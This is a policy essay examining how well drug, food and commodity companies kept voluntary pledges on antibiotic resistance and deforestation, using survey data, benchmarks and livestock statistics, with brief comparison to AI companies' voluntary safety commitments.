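# What corporate pledges on antibiotics and deforestation suggest about voluntary AI safety commitments

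## What is a joint industry pledge, and when has it been kept?

A joint pledge is a public promise that several companies, usually competitors, make together without a law requiring it. When companies in one industry make similar promises separately, these are parallel pledges. Neither kind is legally binding. In the Davos Declaration of January 2016, for example, drug and diagnostics companies promised to fight antibiotic resistance, but signatories may add or remove their names at any time (AMR Review, *Declaration by the Pharmaceutical, Biotechnology and Diagnostics Industries on Combating Antimicrobial Resistance*, 2016). Companies join such promises for several reasons, including pressure from campaigners and fear of regulation. A reason specific to joint pledges is that no company wants to bear a cost its rivals avoid.

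In frontier AI commitments, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models publicly promise to test them for severe risks, publish a safety framework (a policy on that testing), and take precautions when a model reaches a given level of danger. As with the antibiotic and forest pledges, each company bears the burden of its own caution while everyone shares the benefit. Those older pledges have ten to twenty years of results to learn from.

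### The two harms

Antibiotics kill bacteria or stop them growing, but in a large population a few bacteria may carry a mutation, or a gene picked up from another microbe, that lets them survive the drug. Treatment kills off or holds back their competitors, and the survivors multiply and spread from person to person, or between people and animals. According to the World Health Organization's (WHO) *Antimicrobial resistance explained*, resistance develops naturally, but inappropriate use makes it worse. An antibiotic taken for a viral cold, or fed to healthy pigs to make them grow faster, favours resistant bacteria just as a necessary course does, without curing anyone. WHO's fact sheet *Antimicrobial resistance* (2026) gives an estimate of more than 4.7 million deaths associated with bacterial resistance in 2021.

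"Associated" in that sentence means that the study compared the real world with one in which the patients with resistant infections had no infection at all, as CIDRAP's *Study forecasts more than 39 million deaths from antimicrobial resistance by 2050* explains. The study also compared the real world with one in which the same patients had the same infections but the drugs still worked. That comparison gave a toll of 1.14 million, which *Nearly 2 million deaths per year by 2050* reports alongside the larger number. The smaller count measures only what resistance adds to the danger of an infection, so it is better for judging a promise to slow resistance.

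People clear forest for farming because cleared land usually earns its holder more than standing forest does. The holder can sell the timber, graze cattle on the new pasture, and later plant soy or oil palm or sell the land to someone who will. Permanent agriculture accounted for about 86% of deforestation over the past decade, according to the Forest Declaration Assessment's *Summary for policymakers* (2025), written by a coalition of researchers and civil society groups that tracks forest pledges. Some of the produce is eaten in the country that grew it, and the rest is exported. Traders and slaughterhouses are few compared with the farms they buy from, and forest pledges mostly work through them. These buyers promise to refuse goods from land cleared after a cut-off date.

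The world lost about 7 million hectares of forest in 2025, an area the size of the Republic of Ireland and 15% less than in 2024, according to the coalition's newest assessment, reported in Nitnaware's *Global deforestation falls 15 per cent, but world remains off track* (2026). Losses had averaged 8.3 million hectares a year in 2018–2020 and barely changed between 2021 and 2024, according to allAfrica's *La déforestation recule, mais son éradication d'ici 2030 est hors de portée* (2026). The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has a higher estimate of 10.9 million hectares a year for 2015–2025, according to Dwyer's *UN report* (2025). It compiles figures reported by countries, while the coalition starts from satellite data. The two series measure different things, so they can't be combined into one trend.

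### Why each company gains by holding back

Antibiotic resistance and deforestation are both commons problems, in which each user gains by using something shared and everyone bears the loss. With antibiotics, the shared resource is the power of existing drugs to cure. A farmer who doses a healthy herd keeps the extra growth, while the drugs become less effective for future patients, nearly all of whom have no connection to the farm. A forest may well have an owner, but it also benefits people elsewhere by storing carbon, feeding rain to distant fields and sheltering species that live nowhere else. A trader who refuses soy from newly cleared land has to pay more or search longer, while rivals who refuse nothing benefit equally from the steadier climate that results.

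A small example with invented numbers makes the difficulty exact. Ten firms each choose whether to spend 10. Every outlay of 10 creates a benefit of 30, which all ten firms share equally, so each receives 3 from it. A firm that spends therefore gets back 3 of its own 10 and is 7 worse off than if it had abstained. The other firms' choices do not change that difference:

| How many of the other nine spend | Firm's result if it spends | Firm's result if it abstains |
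|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 9 | 20 | 27 |

If all ten firms spend, each ends up 20 ahead. A firm that abstains while the other nine spend ends up 27 ahead. It is a free rider, a company that benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. If each firm follows its own interest, nobody spends and all end up with nothing, though all would have preferred that everyone spend.

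With the same numbers, a pledge can cover part of an industry and still be fragile. Four firms that sign and spend are each 2 better off than if nobody acted, while the six outsiders each gain 12 without spending anything. Any one of the four could gain 7 more by quietly dropping out, provided the other three carried on. Signing a declaration changes none of these figures. A firm would change its choice only if abstaining cost it more than 7, such as through a lost customer or a fine.

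Unlike in the example, firms in real industries differ in size, which sometimes helps. A firm large enough to capture more than a third of the total benefit would spend the 10 even if no other firm did.

Research into new antibiotics fits the pattern badly. The shared good is a new drug, but doctors want to reserve a good new antibiotic for infections that nothing else will cure, so that resistance builds slowly. This leaves the seller with very few sales. Competitors who shirk are a secondary problem, since a company with no competitors would face the same poor return. Alongside their own promises, the Davos signatories asked governments for ways of paying that weaken the link between an antibiotic's profitability and the volume sold, as AMR Review records. A promise to invest more in antibiotics is thus partly a promise to lose money unless somebody else acts, which asks more of a company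 than refusing a shipment of soy does. Large research-based drug companies now have 35% fewer antimicrobial projects in development than five years ago, according to the Access to Medicine Foundation's *2026 Antimicrobial Resistance Benchmark* (2026).

### Four tests of a pledge

People who disagree about whether companies kept a pledge are often answering different questions. Four tests keep the questions apart:

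1. The act: the companies did what they promised to do.
2. Behaviour: the practice that causes the harm changed, on farms, in factories or in purchasing.
3. The harm: resistance or forest loss itself fell.
4. The cause: the change can be traced to the pledge, and not to a law, a shift in prices or chance.

When companies promise something concrete, such as buying no soy from newly cleared land, keeping the promise requires the behaviour the pledge is meant to produce. A company that promises only to publish a policy or "support" a goal can keep its promise and still buy from the same ranches. The effect of keeping a pledge therefore depends heavily on its wording. The Davos signatories committed themselves to "encouraging" better use of antibiotics and "supporting" wider access to them, and a company could meet those commitments by doing very little.

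A pledge can change companies' behaviour without reducing the harm, usually because of leakage, which means the harm moves to places, products or companies outside the pledge. If signatories refuse cattle from a newly cleared ranch but a slaughterhouse that hasn't signed buys them, the signatories' supply chains are cleaner but the forest is no better off.

The evidence also gets harder to find further down the list. A company's own report may be enough to show that it published a policy, but showing that its behaviour changed requires independent monitoring. To show that the harm fell, researchers need measurements of whole regions or populations, including the parts no signatory touches. It is hardest to show that the pledge caused the fall, because nobody can directly observe what would have happened without it.

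Most of the fall in global forest loss in 2025 came from Latin America. The coalition behind the assessment credits government measures for the decline there, including a revived action plan for the Amazon and closer surveillance in Brazil, allAfrica reports. Food companies' zero-deforestation policies may also have contributed, but the global total cannot show whether they did.

Companies can keep a pledge even when the pledge isn't what caused them to change. Suppose five pork companies promise in 2020 to stop giving their pigs medically important antibiotics, those that doctors also use to treat people, by the end of 2023. All five stop on time, and independent inspectors confirm that use on their farms has dropped from 100 units per tonne of meat to zero. But the government bans the practice in 2022, and use at companies that never signed also drops from 100 to zero in the same months.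 The five companies have kept their pledge, but it has made no visible difference to their antibiotic use.

If there were no ban, but higher drug prices led the non-signatories to cut their use from 100 to 60, their use would fall by 40 and the signatories' by 100. The pledge might then account for the difference of 60. This is an upper estimate. Companies that were going to stop anyway are the most likely to sign, because the promise requires the least change from them, so the 60 would include any cuts they had already planned.

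A pledge can fail the test of cause because someone investigated and found another explanation for the outcome, or because nobody has made the comparison. Only the first is evidence against the pledge. A declaration usually contains several promises, and the same companies may keep one and drop another. The tests therefore apply to each promise separately, since a single grade for the whole document would hide these differences.

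### The pledges

The main pledges run from 2006 to 2024. The table includes parallel pledges where companies in one industry made much the same promise separately.

| Date | Who signed | What they promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2006 | Soy traders in Brazil, through their two trade associations (the Amazon soy moratorium) | To buy no soy grown on Amazon land cleared after that month; the signatories later moved the cut-off date to July 2008 | At once; for two years at first, then renewed |
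| October 2009 | Brazil's largest meatpackers, in an agreement with Greenpeace | To buy no cattle from Amazon ranches that cleared forest after the agreement | Direct suppliers first, the ranches behind them within two years |
| November 2010 | The Consumer Goods Forum, a global association of retailers and manufacturers | To help achieve zero net deforestation, through purchases of soy, palm oil, beef, and paper and pulp | 2020 |
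| From December 2013 | Wilmar, the largest palm oil trader, then other large traders (parallel pledges) | No deforestation, no planting on peat, no exploitation of workers or communities | Each company set its own |
| From 2014 | Large US chicken producers and restaurant chains (parallel pledges) | To stop or reduce the use of medically important antibiotics in the chickens they raise or buy | Each company set its own |
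| September 2014 | Companies, governments and civil society groups (the New York Declaration on Forests) | To support the goal of ending deforestation for farm commodities | 2020 |
| January 2016 | 85 companies and nine industry associations (the Davos Declaration) | To encourage appropriate use of antibiotics, invest more in research and support affordable access | None |
| September 2016 | 13 large drug companies (the Roadmap that followed the Davos Declaration) | To act on pollution from antibiotic factories, support careful use and affordable access, and collaborate more openly on discovery | 2020 |
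| November 2022 | Large commodity traders and meatpackers (the Agriculture Sector Roadmap to 1.5°C) | To end forest clearing linked to the soy, beef and palm oil they trade | 2025 |
| July 2023 | Seven US AI companies, at the White House | To test models before release and share information about their risks, among other things | None |
| May 2024 | 16 AI companies, at a summit in Seoul | To publish safety frameworks for their most capable models | February 2025 |

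The promises also differ in kind. The soy traders and the meatpackers promised to refuse particular goods from particular land, which an outsider with satellite images and sales records can check. The Consumer Goods Forum promised to help achieve zero net deforestation, an outcome its members do not control, and "net" would allow new planting to offset the cutting of old forest. Both companies and governments signed the New York Declaration, so a missed goal does not by itself show which of them fell short.

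## Did drug companies do what they promised on antibiotics in 2016?

The companies did much of what they promised about factory waste, some of it ahead of schedule. Over the same decade, most of the large companies cut back their research on new antibiotics. The promises on access and careful use are harder to judge because they were loosely worded.

### What the companies signed

The Davos Declaration, which companies and trade associations from 18 countries signed in January 2016, made broad commitments on research, access and careful use in both people and livestock. The promise to invest more in research was softer than it sounds. The companies undertook to continue and extend joint projects with universities and public bodies, according to *Combating antimicrobial resistance*, a page from EFPIA, Europe's drug industry federation.

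In return, the drug companies also wanted governments to commit to "allocating the funds needed to create a sustainable and predictable market" (McKenna, 2016, *Pharma Industry Calls on Governments to Fund New Antibiotics*).

In September 2016 a smaller group turned the Declaration into a longer list, the *Industry Roadmap for Progress on Combating Antimicrobial Resistance* (2016). The industry's own count is 13 signatories, although a copy on GSK's website has 14 different names. The companies made 15 numbered promises under four headings:

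| Subject | What the companies promised | Deadline | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory waste | Review their own plants and suppliers; agree a common framework for antibiotic discharge and start applying it; find a way to show openly that supply chains comply; set science-based discharge targets | Framework in 2018, targets in 2020 | Mostly the companies themselves |
| Appropriate use | Support education of doctors and patients; review their own marketing; keep sharing data on resistance; help curb sales without prescription | Marketing review by the end of 2017 | Partly on governments and health services |
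| Access | Help remove supply bottlenecks; develop new business models; act against counterfeit and substandard drugs | None | New ways of paying that give companies "an adequate return" |
| Research | Promote incentives such as lump-sum payments; collaborate more in early research; support clinical trial networks; help share data on old antibiotics | None | New incentives from governments |

Only three of the 15 promises included a date, and two of those were about waste. None of the four research promises committed a company to spend a specific amount or keep a specific number of projects going. The first research promise was to lobby for better incentives.

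The signatories did write in their introduction that they were "committed" to investing in research. But they also wrote that solving the economic problems of antibiotics was "necessary to attract sustained investment", which a company could cite if critics accused it of breaking that commitment by stopping its research. The signatories favoured an incentive called a market entry reward, a large payment to a company when its new antibiotic reaches the market, regardless of how much doctors then use it. They said the reward should be "adequate" but not how large that was, so nobody can establish when governments would have done enough.

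### What the companies reported spending

In 2017 the signatories set up a coalition, the AMR Industry Alliance, to track their promises by surveying its members. In the first survey, 36 of 101 member companies replied, and 22 of them reported together spending at least $2 billion in 2016 on research relevant to resistance, according to the alliance's *Tracking Progress to Address AMR* (2018). In the second, 65 of 91 members replied, and 56 reported a total of about $1.6 billion for 2018, according to the alliance's *2020 Progress Report* (2020). The alliance funded a third survey, which RAND Europe, a research institute, carried out in 2021, according to AMR Insights (2021). The total in that survey was at least $1.8 billion a year, according to the alliance's press release *AMR Industry Progress Report*.

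Different companies answered each survey, so the fall of a fifth in the total and its partial recovery may not reflect changes in what companies spent. If a company with a $200 million antibiotics programme answers one survey and skips the next, the total drops by $200 million even if the company's spending stays the same. New respondents raise the total, and 35 of the 65 companies that replied in 2019 were biotechnology firms, which are usually small.

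The alliance warned that the first two surveys were hard to compare because their methods and participants differed, and some companies gave only a range. All three totals are also minimums, so even their order is uncertain. The second total was lower although more companies reported, which would make the fall more worrying if the original 22 were all among the later 56 and everyone had counted in the same way. A separate total for the companies that replied every time would have avoided most of these problems.

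The totals also combine spending on new drugs with spending on vaccines and diagnostic tests, which makes them a weaker test of the research promise. Makers of diagnostics increased their spending between the first two surveys, so spending on new antibiotics could have fallen faster than the total.

Exits from antibiotic research are easier to verify than spending on it. Novartis, Sanofi and AstraZeneca, which had all signed the Roadmap, pulled out between the alliance's first report in January 2018 and its second in January 2020. Two smaller antibiotic companies, Achaogen and Melinta, went bankrupt in the same period. The retreat was not surprising, since half of the large research companies had said in the first survey that they would probably cut investment if no new incentives appeared.

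### What an outside count found

The Access to Medicine Foundation, a Dutch non-profit that publishes the Antimicrobial Resistance Benchmark, counts research projects instead of dollars. It includes projects to develop drugs and vaccines against the microbes that health authorities consider most urgent. According to the foundation, eight large companies had 77 such projects in 2020. Its *Sustained involvement in R&D from large pharma companies* (2021) reported 92 in 2021. By 2026 the number had fallen to 60, according to *Antimicrobial resistance is outpacing the industry's efforts to fight it, report finds* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026). So the decline was not continuous from 2016, since the count rose between 2020 and 2021.

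GSK has half of the remaining projects. It had 31 in 2021 and has 30 now, while the other companies' combined total fell from 61 to 30. Pfizer went from 13 to eight. The percentages in the 2026 Benchmark imply that MSD (Merck & Co.'s name outside North America) went from about 13 to two, and Johnson & Johnson from about 14 to five. Johnson & Johnson ended its infectious disease and vaccine research in 2023. These three companies all signed the Roadmap, and together they account for roughly 25 of the 32 projects lost.

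The Access to Medicine Foundation found that only three of the seven large companies, GSK, Otsuka and Shionogi, are still developing innovative antimicrobials, meaning drugs that could work where older ones fail because of resistance. The other four are working on vaccines or on new uses and versions of existing drugs. Both can help patients, and a vaccine can prevent an infection that would otherwise need an antibiotic, but neither replaces a drug that has stopped working. Otsuka never signed the Roadmap, so two of the six signatories among these companies are still doing the research most needed against resistance.

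The 92 projects counted in 2021 and the 60 counted in 2026 belong to the same seven large companies. The 2021 Benchmark also covered an eighth, Novartis, which had no qualifying project that year. The Access to Medicine Foundation dropped Novartis from the 2026 edition after the company spun off its generics business, Sandoz, in 2023, according to the foundation's *Antimicrobial Resistance Benchmark 2026 Methodology* (2025).

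The change in the list of microbes is a bigger problem. In 2021 the foundation counted projects against threats named by either WHO or the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. For 2026 it dropped the US list, used an updated WHO list for bacteria, and added WHO's new list of dangerous fungi. At least one vaccine in the 2021 count targeted *C. difficile*, a gut infection that is on the US list but not on WHO's. Such a project could drop out of the count even if work on it continued. The extra fungi would tend to raise the 2026 count. The 35% figure is therefore approximate, but the change of list does not explain the closure of Johnson & Johnson's research programme.

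The Benchmark is also consistent with the alliance's surveys. The alliance's last total dates from 2021, when the number of projects at large companies was near its peak, and it includes dozens of smaller firms. Spending can also rise while the number of projects falls, since one late-stage trial can cost more than several laboratory programmes.

Smaller companies have taken over some of the work. The eight that the foundation assessed have 18 projects in total, and six of the eight are developing something innovative. But they have little to fall back on if a project fails. A ninth company, Pulmocide, was due to appear in the 2026 Benchmark until it stopped the trial of its only qualifying project in January 2026.

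### Did governments fail to do their part?

The industry responds to these figures by saying that it asked for a working market and did not get one. In 2020 the AMR Industry Alliance reported that no country had fundamentally changed how it values and pays for antimicrobials since the alliance's first report. It also reported that none had introduced a new "pull incentive", which rewards a company for bringing a drug to market, unlike a research grant, which pays for work along the way. In the same report, 74% of surveyed companies said they were likely to invest more if the market improved.

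That complaint was fair in 2020 but is less so now. In May 2024, after a trial, Britain's National Health Service formally adopted a subscription scheme, under which it pays a fixed annual fee for access to certain new antimicrobials, however many doses doctors prescribe. This is close to what the Davos signatories had requested. Sweden and Japan have also adopted new ways of buying antimicrobials.

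The European Union chose a different method. In December 2025 it reached a provisional agreement to give companies that develop a new antibiotic a transferable voucher, which extends the market protection of another medicine. A company with a best-selling drug might pay a great deal for the extra time without competitors. Buyers of that drug would bear the cost, which would not appear as a separate item in a health budget.

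These reforms came too late for the 2026 Benchmark to show whether they work. Johnson & Johnson closed its programme in 2023, before the British scheme became permanent, and the foundation's data end in September 2025, three months before the European agreement. New drugs commonly take 10 to 15 years to develop, so even a generous reward in 2024 would have added few projects by 2025. It might have persuaded companies to keep existing projects, but companies consider worldwide sales when deciding whether to stay in the field, and Britain accounts for a small share of those sales.

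Poor returns clearly made leaving attractive, but they did not make it inevitable. All seven companies faced much the same market, yet GSK kept nearly all its projects. Pfizer and Shionogi each have a drug in the British scheme, but the foundation considers Shionogi's pipeline the most innovative of the seven, while Pfizer is developing no medicine that meets any of WHO's criteria for innovation.

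The survey answers about future investment also deserve some suspicion, because companies asking governments for money have an obvious reason to say they would spend more if they got it. The way to test this is to pay them, which governments have so far done only on a small scale. It is reasonable to accept that the industry's main condition went largely unmet for most of the decade, but it is unknown whether the large companies would have kept their research going if governments had met it.

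### The AMR Action Fund

In 2020 large drug companies launched the AMR Action Fund, which planned to invest about $1 billion in smaller companies and bring two to four new antibiotics to patients by 2030. Unlike the Roadmap's research promise, the fund had a set sum and a deadline. Spread evenly over ten years, the money comes to about $100 million a year, or roughly 6% of what alliance members reported investing annually. That can help a small company with one drug in trials, but it does not replace the programmes that the large companies closed.

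The fund has had one approval so far. In April 2024 US regulators approved pivmecillinam, a treatment for urinary tract infections from Utility Therapeutics, a company the fund had backed. The AMR Action Fund's *How We Invest* describes it as the first new treatment for these infections in the United States in 20 years. Doctors in Scandinavia had already prescribed it for decades, so it counts towards the target only if "new antibiotic" includes drugs newly available in America.

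Other investments have had mixed results. In August 2025, Venatorx licensed the world rights to one of its drugs, then ready for final-stage trials, to Basilea, a Swiss company. A second Venatorx drug, cefepime–taniborbactam, was under regulatory review when the 2026 Benchmark appeared. By then Venatorx and a non-profit partner had agreed to end their collaboration on it. F2G has an innovative antifungal in late-stage trials, which would help patients but is not an antibiotic. The portfolio no longer includes BiomX, which worked on viruses that attack bacteria. The target could still be met, but that depends on drugs that regulators had yet to approve.

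### Access and appropriate use

The Roadmap signatories promised to review their marketing by the end of 2017 and to drop anything that encouraged careless use. In the alliance's first survey, 70% of the companies that replied had reviewed their marketing or intended to. In the second, 80% reported that their marketing supported careful use. Both figures cover all respondents, whether or not they had signed the Roadmap, so they don't show which signatories met the deadline. Only half of the companies in the second survey measured whether their plans for appropriate use had any effect.

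The companies that signed the Roadmap also promised to continue sharing their data on where resistance was spreading. Johnson & Johnson's monitoring programme for its tuberculosis drug bedaquiline ended in 2019, and the company no longer reports taking part in any such work. Sanofi, another signatory, reports none either. The promise set no numerical target, but neither company appears to have kept it.

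On access, companies mostly promised to work with others, which makes a broken promise almost impossible to prove. In the alliance's second survey, 81% of respondents said they had a strategy for improving access, but only 32% of reporting companies published theirs. A better test, used in the Benchmark, is whether a company has registered its drugs in the countries that need them. Without registration, which is a regulator's permission to sell a drug, a company usually has no ordinary way to supply patients there.

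The large companies had registered each product for which they disclosed data in an average of 24 of the 113 mainly low- and middle-income countries that the foundation examined. For patented medicines, the average rose from 11 countries in 2021 to 16 in 2026. Registrations of older medicines changed little overall, although Pfizer increased its average from 17 countries to 29. In 17 sub-Saharan African countries, none of the companies assessed had registered a child-friendly version of any antimicrobial examined. Some of those countries lack a regulator that could approve one, but companies had already registered the adult versions in ten of the 17.

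### Factory waste

Factories that make antibiotics can release some of the drug in their wastewater. Bacteria in the river below then live in a weak dose, and those with some resistance have an advantage. To set a limit, scientists estimate the highest concentration that should have no such effect, known as the predicted no-effect concentration. In outline, the calculation goes like this:

1. Collect laboratory measurements of how much of the drug is needed to stop each of many kinds of bacteria from growing, and take a value near the bottom of the range, where the most sensitive bacteria are.
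2. Divide it by 10. Resistant bacteria can gain an advantage at concentrations well below the one that stops growth, because a weak dose still slows their competitors.
3. Do a separate calculation for other life in the water. Take the highest concentration that causes no harm in the most sensitive test on algae, small crustaceans or fish, and divide that by a safety factor too.
4. Use the lower of the two results as the limit.

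If an imaginary antibiotic stops the most sensitive bacteria at 8 micrograms per litre, dividing by a safety factor of 10 gives 0.8. If algae tolerate 20 micrograms per litre, dividing by the same factor gives 2. The limit is the lower result, 0.8 micrograms per litre. It is predicted from laboratory tests, and bacteria in a real river may behave differently.

Real limits are typically around a microgram per litre. The alliance gave the example of a factory producing 200 million tablets a year and releasing 100 cubic metres of wastewater a day. At one microgram of antibiotic per litre, a year's wastewater would contain about 36 grams, enough for some 70 tablets.

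The Roadmap companies had given themselves until 2020 to set these limits. The alliance published them for about 120 antibiotics in 2018, along with the common framework due that year. The framework contains minimum requirements for factories and a method for assessing their risks. These two clauses pass the first test of a pledge, which is whether companies did what they promised.

Applying the framework took longer. By June 2019 members had assessed 92% of their 208 antibiotic factories. The alliance's headline figure was that 82% of those assessed met the requirements "wholly or in part", but only 44% of members' own factories met them fully. Members had assessed 32% of their suppliers' sites, and a third of those met the requirements in full, so only about one supplier site in ten was known to comply fully.

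Members then met the discharge limits faster than they had forecast, at least in their own plants. In 2019 they expected 56% of the products made there to meet the limits within three years. By the 2021 survey they had assessed 88% of products, and 87% of those met the limits, or about 77% of the total. The set of companies responding had changed again, though, and they assessed their own compliance.

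In 2022 the alliance turned its framework into a formal manufacturing standard, and in 2023 BSI, the British standards body, began independently certifying products against it. By the end of 2025 BSI had issued 100 certificates, covering production in more than 20 countries, according to the AMR Industry Alliance's *2025 Year In Review*. This fulfils the promise to find a practical way of showing that supply chains comply, although manufacturers choose which products to submit. Members reported making 624 antibiotic products at their own plants in 2019, so most products probably still lack a certificate.

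The Benchmark's results for 17 large research and generics companies are less favorable. Seven report that everything they make in their own plants meets the limits, but another seven disclose nothing about their own plants. The number that disclose how well their suppliers comply rose from four in 2021 to eight in 2026, partly because two of the eight, Hikma and Sandoz, were not in the 2021 sample. The other nine still disclose nothing about suppliers. Three companies, Aurobindo, GSK and Sandoz, report full compliance by both their own plants and their suppliers.

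The companies also use a generous definition of compliance. Each one that reports complying means that the antibiotic concentration is within the limit in the river, after the waste has mixed with clean water. Suppose the imaginary factory above releases 80 grams of antibiotic a day in 100 cubic metres of wastewater. The concentration in the pipe is 800 micrograms per litre, a thousand times the limit. If the river dilutes it a thousandfold, the factory complies, but bacteria in the pipe or near its outlet are still exposed to the full concentration. WHO recommended in 2024 that factories meet the limit before the waste leaves the pipe, and none of the 17 companies reports doing so.

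The pledge is a plausible cause of the progress that did occur. The companies wrote the framework when there was no global regulation of antibiotic discharge, and members must work towards the standard to stay in the alliance. But governments and large buyers, including in China and India, have also started to tighten their requirements, and nobody has compared members with similar factories outside the alliance. The compliance figures also don't show whether antibiotic resistance has fallen. Patients excrete far more antibiotic into the environment than factories release, so even perfect compliance would prevent only a small part of the pollution, though that part is important near the factories.

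Most of the world's production lies outside these figures. The alliance estimated in 2020 that its members supplied about one third of the world's antibiotics. Their true share could be lower, because the sales data behind the estimate leave out India, one of the largest producers. The 17 companies in the Benchmark have 30.7% of the antibiotic and antifungal market by value, but many of them are also in the alliance, so the two shares can't be added together. The alliance has tried to reach companies beyond its members. It supported a pilot with six local companies in India, and Medicines for Europe, a trade association, committed to making the framework a condition of membership for its generics companies.

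## Did farmers and food companies cut antibiotic use in animals?

Antibiotic sales per kilogram of UK livestock more than halved between 2014 and 2024, but most of the fall came before the livestock sectors published their voluntary targets. In the United States, sales fell by a third in the year that drug makers' voluntary withdrawal of growth-promotion uses took full effect, but have since partly recovered. American chicken companies also cut their antibiotic use sharply, while companies that buy beef have shown little progress. The Davos signatories had promised to encourage careful use in livestock too, but these changes came from separate arrangements.

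### The UK livestock targets

In 2016, after its AMR Review recommended limits on farm use, the UK government set a goal of cutting antibiotic sales to 50 milligrams per kilogram of livestock by 2018, from 62 in 2014. It also asked each livestock sector to set its own voluntary targets. The sectors did so through the Responsible Use of Medicines in Agriculture Alliance (RUMA), a group of farming, veterinary and food organisations, which published the first set in October 2017.

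The measure, mg/kg, is the weight of active ingredient sold in a year divided by the estimated weight of the country's livestock. Ten tonnes of antibiotics sold for a million tonnes of animals comes to 10 mg/kg. A smaller herd doesn't lower the figure by itself, because if farmers keep half as many animals and buy half as many drugs, it stays the same.

The UK has since adopted different standard animal weights, which makes every figure lower. According to FarmingUK's *UK pig antibiotic use down 72% in a decade* (2026), pig farmers used 77.2 mg/kg in 2025 on the old measure and 44.8 mg/kg on the new one. The government's 50 mg/kg goal uses the old measure, but all the UK figures below use the new one.

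Drug companies have had to report antibiotic sales to the Veterinary Medicines Directorate, a government agency, since 2005. Sales are somewhat higher than use because some drugs expire on the shelf. Sales figures also don't show which species received a drug that can be given to several. The agency relies on voluntary records from the livestock sectors for that information. In 2024 those sectors reported using about 90 tonnes, less than half of the 194 tonnes sold for all animals, including pets. Records for cattle and sheep cover only part of the sector, so nobody can properly judge the targets for them.

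UK sales of antibiotics for food-producing animals fell by 57% between 2014 and 2024, from 36.0 mg/kg to 15.6, according to the Veterinary Medicines Directorate's *UK-VARSS 2024 Highlights*. Sales of the antibiotics most critical to human medicine fell by 84%, from 0.38 mg/kg to 0.06. Because doses differ between drugs, total sales can fall even if farmers treat just as many animals. For example, a farmer who replaces a drug given at 20 milligrams per kilogram of body weight with one given at 5 cuts the total by three quarters. Several of the critical drugs need only small doses, but their sales fell too, so a switch to them does not explain the overall drop.

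Progress has stalled since 2022, when sales were 15.7 mg/kg. In 2025 sales rose 2% to 15.9 mg/kg, still 56% below 2014, according to EconoTimes' *UK Food-Producing Animal Antibiotic Sales Rise 2%, Still 56% Below 2014* (2026). Pig farmers cut their use by 11% that year and poultry-meat producers reached a record low, but disease outbreaks pushed use up in some other sectors, as FarmingUK's *Animal antibiotic sales remain 56% below 2014 levels despite slight rise* (2026) reports. RUMA has further targets for 2025–2029.

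### Did the targets cause the fall?

Most of the decade's fall in sales came before RUMA published its targets. About 64% of the fall had happened by 2016, when sales were 22.9 mg/kg, and about 82% by the end of 2017, when sales were 19.3 mg/kg and the targets were barely two months old. The targets can therefore account for roughly a fifth of the fall, or a third if sectors started cutting in 2017 because they knew targets were coming.

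The sectors also behaved quite differently once they had targets:

| Sector | First figure (mg/kg) | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 159.9 (2015) | 78.6 | 50.0 |
| Broilers (chickens raised for meat) | 20.3 (2014) | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Turkeys | 108.1 (2014) | 22.3 | 19.7 |
| Salmon | 16.1 (2017) | 16.1 | 8.1 |

Chicken producers had made nearly all their cuts by 2017, as part of an older voluntary effort that their trade body, the British Poultry Council, started in 2011. Pig farmers kept cutting after 2017, and their record is the best evidence that the targets helped. Their target for 2020 was 99 units on the old measure, equivalent to about 57 on the new one. They reached 61.0 in 2020 and 50.7 in 2021, so they met the target a year late.

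Salmon farmers increased their antibiotic use at first, reaching 43.1 mg/kg in 2021, before use came down. Gamebird rearers used 10.3 tonnes, about half the 20.0 tonnes they used in 2016 but nearly double their 2020 use. That is almost as much as the 11.2 tonnes the reporting broiler producers used.

There is no group of similar UK farms without targets to compare these sectors with. Antibiotic sales also fell steeply in the Netherlands, Germany and France in the 2010s, under national targets or laws, which suggests that UK farmers would have cut back somewhat without RUMA. Government pressure and the sectors' own programmes together probably caused much of the UK fall, but the data don't show how much each contributed. The European Union banned the use of antibiotics for growth promotion in 2006, when the UK was a member, so the fall came from UK farmers using fewer antibiotics to treat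 and prevent disease, which are harder uses to give up.

### What happened to resistance on UK farms

The Veterinary Medicines Directorate tests *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, from healthy pigs and poultry at slaughter. In 2014–2015, 56.7% of samples resisted three or more classes of antibiotic. The share fell to 26.6% by 2023–2024, then rose to 29.0% in the following period. EconoTimes reports that the agency considers one increase too little evidence that the trend has changed. The share of samples that every tested drug could kill rose from 17.9% to 43.2% in 2022–2023, then fell to 35.8% a year later because resistance increased in broilers.

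So resistance did fall along with antibiotic use, at least on farms. Pigs provide further evidence that the two are connected. Their *E. coli* became less resistant to the types of drug that farmers had cut back on. But farmers more than tripled their use of another class, aminoglycosides, from 2 mg/kg in 2015 to 6.8 mg/kg in 2024. Resistance to one of these drugs, neomycin, rose from 3.9% of samples in 2014 to 14% in 2024. A target for total use can hide this kind of switch.

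Cutting antibiotic use doesn't always reduce resistance. Resistance to ciprofloxacin in *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning, rose from 43.6% of broiler samples in 2014 to 70% in 2024, even though poultry producers have almost stopped using drugs of that type. One possible reason is that the resistance mutation does *Campylobacter* little or no harm, so other strains don't outcompete resistant ones once the drug is gone.

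Antibiotic resistance in people is still getting worse, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *Over 400 antibiotic-resistant infections each week in 2025* (2026). The House of Commons Committee of Public Accounts found in 2025 that there had been some progress in reducing antibiotic use in animals but very little on resistant infections in people. This is weak evidence that the farm cuts didn't help, because doctors' prescribing and the spread of infection in hospitals also drive resistance in people, and resistance could have risen faster without the cuts.

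### How a voluntary request became binding in the United States

For decades American farmers could legally use antibiotics to make animals grow faster. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed restricting penicillin and tetracyclines in feed. It never acted on the proposals and withdrew them in 2011, according to *The Most Medicated Bird on the Table* (2026), an analysis by the animal advocacy group Farm Forward.

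In December 2013 the FDA instead asked makers of medically important antibiotics for feed and water to remove growth promotion from their labels within three years and put the remaining uses under a veterinarian's control. The two largest makers, Elanco and Zoetis, agreed the same day, according to MPR News' *Drug companies accept FDA plan to phase out some animal antibiotic uses* (2013). The Pew Charitable Trusts' *FDA Reports that 25 of 26 Antibiotic Makers Will Comply* (2014) records that 25 of the 26 affected companies had agreed in writing by March 2014. The last had joined by July, according to *FDA Secures Full Industry Engagement on Antimicrobial Resistance Strategy* (2014), an FDA notice reposted by the veterinary association AASV.

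The request worked through the label, in three steps:

1. The FDA approves an animal drug for the uses on its label.
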